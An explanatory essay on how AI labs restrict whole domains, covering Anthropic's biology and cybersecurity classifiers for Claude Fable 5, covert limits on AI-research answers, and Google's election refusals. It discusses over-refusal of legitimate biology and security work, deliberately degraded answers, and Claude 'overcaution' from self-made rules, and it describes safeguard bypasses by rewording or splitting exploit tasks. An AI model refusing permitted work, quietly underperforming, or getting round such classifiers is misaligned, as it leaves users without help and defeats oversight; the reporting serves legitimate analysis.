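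The nearest measurement comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, which tested a classifier for conversations where people mainly express themselves, a broader category than emotional support. The classifier caught 78% of these conversations, but only 35% of the conversations it flagged belonged to the category, because people often mix personal disclosures with ordinary requests. If a lab used it to block these conversations, most of the people it turned away would have come for something else.

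## Biology questions in Claude Fable 5: blocked at launch, narrowed two months later

Anthropic knowingly accepted such errors when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question, including many the company considered harmless. Two months later, it let most everyday biology questions through. Biology has its own vocabulary and should be easier to recognise than emotional support, so this is a fairly favourable test of how narrowly a lab can withdraw a use.

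### One model under two names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a few vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Classifiers checked requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. For the first Mythos 5 users, which were organisations defending important software, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity check. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry check for selected researchers. This arrangement depends on leaving the biology knowledge in the weights, because a model without that knowledge would be no use to a vetted vaccine developer.

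When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check files, search results and the model's memory of earlier chats as well as the user's latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user changes back, so one false positive can affect more than one answer. Changing back may trigger another switch because the flagged message is still in the conversation.

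Fallback to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusal, but it suits only some domains. Anthropic was worried about what Fable could do in biology that weaker models could not, so a weaker model could answer most questions with less risk. A lab that wanted to switch off emotional support couldn't do it by handing a widower's messages to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 can console him too. The lab would have to refuse, and anyone whose message was wrongly flagged would get no answer.

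### Earlier gates for weapons questions

Anthropic had already been using much narrower restrictions. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse, although it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Its earlier models had relied on training to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers and exempted some users from them, vetting those users by hand and looking at their organisations' information security. It also paid people who reported universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round the safeguards on almost any request.

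Anthropic calls these systems constitutional classifiers. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model then writes many example requests and replies that follow or break the rules, and the company trains the classifiers on them. To change what is blocked, Anthropic changes the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, but leaves the main model unchanged.

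Anthropic's 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers reported that the first version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. A successor in early 2026 blocked a small set of weapons questions with almost no effect on ordinary users. It ran a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that read every exchange in full.

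### From weapons to most of biology

Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow block because it had become more concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. A group with a laboratory and trained staff has little need to ask how to make a weapon. It can ask for help with steps that also occur in legitimate research, and a block limited to weapons questions will not stop those requests.

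One of Anthropic's tests illustrates the second concern. The company asked its models to predict how small genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use to deliver gene therapies, and the data were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Mythos 5 outperformed software built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, although shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this context.

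Another test paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without one outperformed every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

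Six pairs working on one problem are weak evidence, and since all of them had the model, the test can't show how the generalists would have done without it. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new kind of biological weapon, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It had not established the danger and blocked biology as a precaution.

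A narrow block is difficult even in principle because medical and weapons research overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require growing the germ that causes the disease. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Requests about such work are dual-use, meaning they could serve a beneficial or harmful purpose, and their wording may not reveal which.

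Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Turning biologists away let other users, such as programmers and accountants, get Fable sooner. That may have been a reasonable tradeoff overall, but biologists bore the burden of it.

The block also doesn't protect against anyone who gets access to the model another way, such as by stealing its weights. Anthropic thought that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting at the unrestricted biology abilities if it made a determined attempt.

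### What the 5% average hides

Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers all the safeguards, not only those for biology, and counts a session the same whether one question fell back or twenty did. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology.

If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, and the gates triggered in 90% of those and 1% of all others, the overall rate would be 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.8%. Anthropic could truthfully report that the gates trigger in well under 5% of sessions, even though biologists could hardly use the model for their work.

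Independent testers found roughly this pattern. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, collected their results in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

| Test | Share of tasks refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

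Vals AI, which tests models, scored Fable twice. One score included the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in its place, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The two scores were almost identical on the company's overall index, at 75.14% and 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, they were 93.18% and 55.56%. The GPQA gap comes from questions that the gate stopped and Opus answered correctly, so the gate must have stopped at least 37% of the test.

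Falling back to Opus for the blocked questions raised Fable from 94th to second on GPQA. A student with a biology question would usually have got a good answer from Opus.

Anthropic's figures for its own product suggest that the gate withheld the most from researchers, the people best able to use the model. In blind comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its protein specialists.

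Some of the blocked work was hardly biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates gene activity from sequencing data, and he wanted Fable's help to rewrite it in another programming language. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) recalls spending some time on a detailed plan with testing instructions. The gate flagged the plan at once and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Opus models had already helped him rewrite several similar programs, so he probably lost little, but the gate had flagged a programming task because of the software's subject.

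A switch could happen even on a user's first message. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites a report of fallbacks in Claude's coding tool from Mike Famulare, who studies the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. The classifiers check files and memory, which might explain such cases, because a disease modeller's project files are full of biology before the modeller asks anything.

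The gates also made Fable difficult to test. Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus sometimes took over halfway through a task. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus took over, but the tasks were different, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much fallback lowered the pass rate. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic had begun keeping all prompts for 30 days to help detect misuse, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

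### The August revision

Fable stayed on sale with this gate through the summer, apart from a suspension in June. In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier after several weeks of work in five steps.

1. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in detail so that the gate would let them through.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
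3. It produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on those data.
5. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research.

Much of the work was in defining which questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology were harmless, which Anthropic had to do before it could train a classifier to pass them. The clinicians who wrote crisis rules at the University of California, Irvine, had found that a narrower definition could increase wrongful blocks. Anthropic's retrained classifier reduced them, which is some evidence that narrowing a rule does not inherently cause more wrongful blocks.

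In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People could now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks. Opus 5, a newer model, had taken over the biology questions that still fell back.

The 85% reduction puts an upper limit on the first gate's precision. If the first gate had sent 100 biology requests to Opus, the new one would send about 15 of them. If the new gate still caught everything Anthropic wanted to block, the other 85 or so had fallen back only because the first gate was too broad, so its precision was at most about 15%.

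That calculation depends on what the 85% measures, and Anthropic later described it differently. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, says the safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that description, total fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85%, and the figure doesn't show whether anything changed for researchers. Both descriptions can be true if almost all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions.

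Neither version shows whether the classifier now misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on them, but it gave no miss rate from before or after the change. A classifier that had only become more lenient could also have produced an 85% fall. The detailed rules and the retraining make it more likely that the classifier became better at telling requests apart, but outsiders can't check this without the miss rates.

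Some users noticed less improvement than the figure suggests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The joke is poor evidence of an error rate, but it suggests that the first gate had given Fable a reputation for refusing harmless questions.

### What stayed blocked

Anthropic continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It said the gate still blocks clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. The revision shrank that margin but left dual-use research blocked.

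Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it falls within the margin. If the gate blocks a virologist's legitimate question about a vaccine, that is not a false positive, because Anthropic means to block virology. By the same definition, it is not a false positive when OpenAI's limits on past attacks block a criminology student's question.

The definition can also cost users money. Since at least September 2026, Anthropic has charged developers and other paying users for some requests that its biology classifier stops before Fable has written anything. It says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but it does not give the rates.

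Anthropic offers professional biologists trusted access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. The program gives vetted scientists the Mythos version of the model with safeguards designed for research. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, and only a set of US organisations could use the model. Researchers can now apply for access to the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

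Access to the programme is valuable. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, and nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10% to 15% that is typical in the field. A drug developer who can't get in has to do without that ability or use another company's model.

Checking users solves a problem that better classifiers can't, because a vaccine developer and an attacker may send the same request. But it is slow, and it probably favours established institutions over a student or a small laboratory abroad. A scientific career also doesn't prove good intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*).

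There is no obvious equivalent for emotional support. A lab could exempt licensed therapists from a block, but people who want comfort have no credential to show.

### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card but did not show to the users it affected. The restriction covered requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as designing chips or building systems for training them. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards.

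Fable answered these requests rather than refusing them or passing them to Opus, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original text, which lists three methods Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations while it was running, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

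AI researchers were furious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that the limits could hold back people who build AI to study cancer.

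Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days of the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests already did. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who gets a notice after every blocked request can keep rewording it until a version gets through, and learn where the boundary is. To catch the reworded versions, the lab has to block more harmless requests similar to the target. Someone who doesn't know about a block has no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim a hidden limit more narrowly and release it sooner.

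This trade-off helps explain why the visible biology gate needed such a wide margin. But a false positive does more harm when it is hidden. A student whose code has been deliberately weakened may spend days looking for her own mistake, when a notice would have sent her to another tool. She also can't report the error, so Anthropic would have struggled to learn whether its false positives were as rare as it believed. If a lab applied the same method to emotional support, someone in distress would get a deliberately worse reply, with no sign that they should look for help elsewhere.

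Making the limits visible did not satisfy critics who objected to the limits themselves. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. *Behold Mythos!*, also from *The Batch*, compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products.

Some users were still suspicious long after the reversal. In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a developer, complained that Claude models sabotaged machine learning research, and said he had built a tool that sends Claude's work to other models. An Anthropic spokesman, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves them (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). He attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

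Arbus also said that, during training, Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills to about the level of Claude Opus 5.5. One of these skills is writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Because this kind of limit doesn't block requests, users see no notice. A user who gets poor chip code from Fable 5.2 can't tell from the answer whether the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had trained it to be worse at the task.

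## Cybersecurity requests in Claude Fable 5 and its successors

Fable 5 also launched with a cybersecurity gate, which passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, like the biology gate. Within three days, a report that researchers had bypassed this gate led to the withdrawal of the whole model, including for people who used it for unrelated work such as writing novels or checking accounts.

### Code review, scanning and exploits

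A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner doesn't want, such as showing one customer another customer's account. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Suppose a programmer looks after the website where a hospital's patients book appointments. She might ask a model to:

1. review the code for the login page and fix anything unsafe
2. search all of the website's code for vulnerabilities
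3. write an exploit for one of them, to prove that a stranger could read patients' records.

All of this is normal security work, and the exploit may persuade her manager to pay for repairs. An attacker would gain little from a repaired login page, but he could use a list of vulnerabilities to decide where to try and the exploit to get in. The tasks also overlap, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

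In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, investigating a break-in | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
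| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |

Anthropic says legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk work differ in who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. The hospital programmer's request might not mention either of these, and an attacker could lie about them. Anthropic therefore planned to block this work until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

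The table puts finding vulnerabilities in one of two rows, depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. A classifier would struggle to apply this rule, since nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before someone has found it. The boundary also moves as other models improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell. A trick that got a model to discover this vulnerability in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same trick would now score zero on the company's proposed severity scale, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

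### Blocked attacks and blocked defenders

With the gate on, Fable made no progress on the offensive hacking tasks in Anthropic's launch tests. Nobody was trying to evade the gate in those tests. An outside partner later tested 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

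The gate blocked a strong ability to write exploits. According to Anthropic, the less restricted Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts in a test using flaws in the Firefox browser.

These tests suggest that the gate let through few requests it should have stopped, but they don't measure how much legitimate security work it blocked. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO in June that Fable had sent his routine tasks, including incident response, threat detection and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8.

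Anthropic's July list classifies incident response as benign, so at least some of these blocks were false positives by the company's definition. One expert's experience can't establish an error rate, but Lee was doing ordinary work, not testing what the model would block.

Anthropic had expected such errors. It had given the cybersecurity gate a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch.

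### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers, by rewording their request, had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

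Peter Swire, who teaches at Georgia Tech's cybersecurity school and advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thought the government's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). If he is right, the government chose to end every use of the model because of a concern about one; otherwise, every use ended because Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were.

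About 100 security professionals published an open letter on June 15 demanding that the government reverse the order. They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos. They argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*.

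Defenders had benefited from Anthropic's strongest models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of the browser. But Fable's gate would probably have stopped much of that work. The few organisations with Mythos 5 did lose security help in the suspension. Most other defenders had already been getting Opus 4.8's answers to their security questions, and Anthropic had not suspended Opus 4.8, so they mainly lost Fable's help with ordinary programming.

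According to Stan's summary, the experts also claimed that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its model GLM-5.2. The letter came out three days after the shutdown, too early to know where most users had gone. Stokel-Walker also warned that the order could push companies towards Chinese systems.

The evidence that people could have switched models is stronger than the evidence that they did. In Anthropic's tests, several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Showing that users did switch would require usage figures from rival services for the 19 days Fable was unavailable, and even those might not include people who went back to Opus.

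The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a stricter classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some users soon complained that coding tasks had become more restricted, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

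This looks like a poor tradeoff for users. Tom's Hardware noted that the classifier targets the reported prompt and leaves Fable's ability to find the vulnerabilities intact, so a 99% block rate on one known technique is weak evidence about the next one. If much weaker models can do the same work, blocking it barely hinders an attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that the bypass was minor, but it also had a strong reason to accept the tradeoff because the stricter classifier helped it get the whole model back on sale.

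### Opus 5's two-stage check

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later that summer, checks for cybersecurity misuse in two stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations on every request. If the probe flags something, a second model trained for the purpose judges the user's input and Claude's output. Anthropic had used a similar arrangement for weapons questions earlier in 2026.

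The probe adds little computation because the main model has to compute those activations anyway. A high rate of false alarms from the probe is also acceptable, since the second model can overrule them. If the probe flags 99% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, and the second model confirms 97% of the flagged attacks and 10% of the flagged harmless requests, then together they catch about 96% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless requests.

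- Attacks blocked: 0.99 × 0.97 = 96%
- Harmless requests blocked: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

If attacks are rare, the second model has to read only about one request in twenty. But it never receives the attacks that the probe misses, so the combination can't catch more attacks than the probe alone.

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's safeguards to intervene roughly 85% less often than Fable 5's. Factors other than better detection may explain part of the drop. Anthropic had kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, and the model was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so the company could accept less restrictive safeguards. It also let everyone use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the safeguards were no longer meant to block that use.

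Opus 5's gate still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, which are programs translated from the source code that programmers write into a form that a computer can execute but people can barely read. Defenders usually have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary that a company ships to its customers.

The gate therefore uses the type of file as a clue to who is asking. File type is much easier to detect than intent, but it is sometimes misleading. Attackers can also read open-source code, and an honest researcher who checks a commercial product for flaws may have only the binary.

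### What "60% fewer" means

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, also permits vulnerability searches in source code. Anthropic says its cybersecurity safeguards now produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because of this change. In the same announcement, it tells users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. The two measures differ because interventions also include requests that were correctly stopped.

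A lab can reduce the number of requests it blocks from honest programmers without improving its detector. Suppose it blocks 100 such requests each day, 50 of them searches for vulnerabilities in source code and 50 debugging tasks. If the lab decides to permit the searches, the number falls by half, even if the detector is as likely as ever to mistake debugging for an attack.

OpenAI's rule on past attacks redefined a domain so that more requests were blocked. Anthropic's change is better for users because the hospital programmer now gets the scan she asked for.

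Fable 5.1's gate also seems to have improved in other ways. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Much of the work, such as secure coding and fixing known flaws, was already in the benign category, so the new permission can't explain all of the drop in blocking.

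A more lenient gate could also have produced this result, but then it should have missed more attacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's test of harmful requests, and they resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's did. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic gave for its revised biology gate, but it isn't conclusive, because a test with nearly perfect scores can't reveal small changes.

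People can also split a forbidden task into permitted requests. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours on tasks that each required an exploit for a known vulnerability. It never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, its testers broke a task into small requests that looked defensive or educational, without telling Fable the goal. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own.

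Anthropic's policy allows each of those requests, so a perfectly accurate classifier that judged requests one at a time would have let them all through. Someone could split up emotional support the same way, by asking for a short story, then an explanation of grief, then a kind letter. That would be much easier, because each piece is useful by itself and nobody has to assemble them.

### Vetting security professionals

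Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide updated in October 2026, sets out three levels of trusted access to recent Claude models, including Mythos.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
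| Specialized | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID and must describe their security work, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. For Red Team access, an organisation's own testing team must show evidence such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access together with the US government. Anthropic generally requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, and it prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

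Approval can be quick. Before Fable existed, Claude's coding tool blocked a request from a user named Helton, who describes the experience in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. The error message pointed him to the programme, and Anthropic approved him a few days after he registered. But approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, so even a skilled independent researcher can't get Red Team access.

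OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026 and which also relies on checking users' identities.

Anthropic also shares some of Mythos's abilities without vetting each user so closely. Since August 2026, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of vulnerabilities and suggested fixes, but they can't give Mythos their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because nobody can steer the model towards writing an exploit. The hospital programmer could use Claude Security to get fixes for her vulnerabilities, but not to get an exploit to show her manager.

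### Vetting people who want comfort

A lab that stopped its model from offering emotional support would struggle to decide what a trusted access programme should check. For security work, vetters check whether applicants have a legitimate job to do and whether they might harm others. A person who wants to talk about a divorce has no such job to prove, and the main risk is to that person.

Checking identity and age would help a lab keep teenagers out, but a passport doesn't show whether its owner is lonely, delusional or suicidal. The check would also put people off. Attackers may fear the police, and people in distress may be ashamed to give their names. One person whom Tang and colleagues interviewed was already avoiding the 988 crisis line because she worried about privacy, and she would probably like a chatbot that required photo ID even less.

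Screening for risk would address the real concern more directly. The lab could ask applicants about psychosis, suicidal thoughts and earlier crises, and admit only those who seemed well enough. It would then hold sensitive health records on every applicant, including those it rejected. Applicants would soon learn which answers got them in, and the lab would end up turning away people with serious problems who answered honestly.

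A doctor or therapist could instead vouch for a patient. This is the closest equivalent to a security certificate, and a clinician could follow up if the patient got worse. But some people use chatbots for support because they can't reach or afford a professional, so they couldn't get a referral either. In Illinois, a therapist who arranged for a chatbot to comfort her clients could also break state law.

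A lab could avoid most of these problems by copying Claude Security. It could offer a fixed set of outputs, such as a plan for better sleep or a list of nearby therapists, without vetting anyone, and still block open-ended conversation. That might be enough for the worker who lies awake until three, but it would do little for a widower who wants to talk about his wife.

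## Political questions: Google's election block and DeepSeek's censorship

Google's restriction on election questions applied to everyone, so the company did not need to vet users. In December 2023, Google announced in *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that from early 2024 its chatbot, then called Bard and soon renamed Gemini, would answer only some types of election question. The Chinese company DeepSeek also restricts political subjects, but it trained part of the restriction into its models, and this training may have affected their work on non-political tasks.

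### What Gemini's users saw

TechCrunch reported that by March 2024 Google had begun to apply the restriction around the world, and that Gemini gave a preset message when people asked about parties, candidates or politicians. The message said that Gemini was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search. A news report in the AI Incident Database found that "who is Donald Trump" and "how to register to vote" both got similar replies. According to The Decoder, Gemini also didn't answer when asked who won the 2020 presidential election, and Google told reporters that it avoided all election results worldwide.

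The block reached well beyond voting. Gemini declined to discuss the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. Google also extended the restriction to its AI summaries of search results and to image generation. It said it did this because people rely on Google for current information about candidates, voting and results, and AI can make mistakes as news breaks.

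That reason concerns wrong answers more than users' motives, so Google could block the whole subject, as OpenAI later did with details of past attacks. Google could also send people to Google Search, which already had the information, so a voter lost perhaps a minute. A lab that withdrew emotional support could not send users to a search page that does the same job.

### Missed questions

Gemini's block stopped almost every election prompt in two tests. In *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, Democracy Reporting International asked Gemini five questions in each of ten languages about voting in the 2024 European Parliament elections, and Gemini answered none of them. In *(S)elected Moderation*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tried 100 election prompts in five languages in July 2024, and Gemini refused 98. The other two were requests in German for the latest election news, and Gemini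 replied with mostly irrelevant links to YouTube Music.

Microsoft restricted its chatbot, Copilot, much less consistently. Romano and colleagues tested it with 50 prompts about each of two elections, translating them into other languages and asking each one twice.

| Language | EU election prompts refused | US election prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
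| French | 72% | 74% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| German | 28% | 20% |

The exact wording also mattered. Copilot refused 81% of prompts that used the term "European parliamentary" but only 62% when the researchers replaced it with "Euro", which is consistent with a block that relies partly on wording.

German speakers therefore got answers that English speakers did not, and some were wrong. In Democracy Reporting International's test, Copilot answered 30 of 50 questions, 11 of them at least partly incorrectly. It relied on an article about elections for staff representatives in companies to tell one German user how to appeal against the European election result.

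Copilot's refusal rates also changed quickly, so a regulator that tested it once would have had little idea how it would behave a few months later. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the test after three months and found that refusals in English had fallen from 90% to 30%. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* found a rise for German state elections, from about 35% of questions blocked in August 2024 to about 80% after the researchers had reported the gaps to Microsoft. Even then, Copilot blocked some types of question about parties or candidates only 2% of the time.

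Gemini's near-perfect record applied only to Google's own chatbot. Developers can also connect their software to the same Gemini models through an interface called an API. Romano and colleagues found no election block there, so businesses could still build an election assistant on those models. When the researchers asked for a campaign to dissuade Dutch people from voting, two of the three Gemini models they tested supplied methods. AlgorithmWatch judged 45% to 60% of the API's answers about the German elections to be inaccurate.

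### Refusing or risking a wrong answer

Democracy Reporting International considered Gemini's refusals responsible, reasoning that voters are better off getting no answer and looking elsewhere than getting a partly wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which almost never refused, gave 38 acceptable answers to the same 50 questions and 12 that were at least partly wrong. I think the argument for refusing is good when the question is about a registration deadline, since a voter who is given the wrong date can lose their vote, while one who gets no answer only has to look it up.

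It is weaker for questions whose answers don't change or that other chatbots handle well. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024) put six questions to three chatbots, and Gemini declined all of them. One was about patient satisfaction with the health service under an earlier government. Another was about the deadline to register to vote, which ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity both gave correctly.

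The researchers asked almost entirely about elections, so these tests measured how often Gemini refused election questions (sensitivity) but not how often it answered questions that had little to do with an election (specificity). The refusals to answer questions about the assassination attempt suggest that the block also prevented a fair amount of help with related topics, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate a rate.

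### The 2026 midterms

Gemini still avoided politics, among other subjects, in March 2025, according to Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025). By June 2026, Google had changed course. In a quick test reported in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search, answered election questions, though ordinary search results still left out AI summaries on the subject.

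In September, Google said that for the November midterms it would show polling places and registration deadlines from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects such data, along with live results from the Associated Press (Richardson, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026). Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) says the voting data would be available in Search and AI Mode and would reach the Gemini app "soon".

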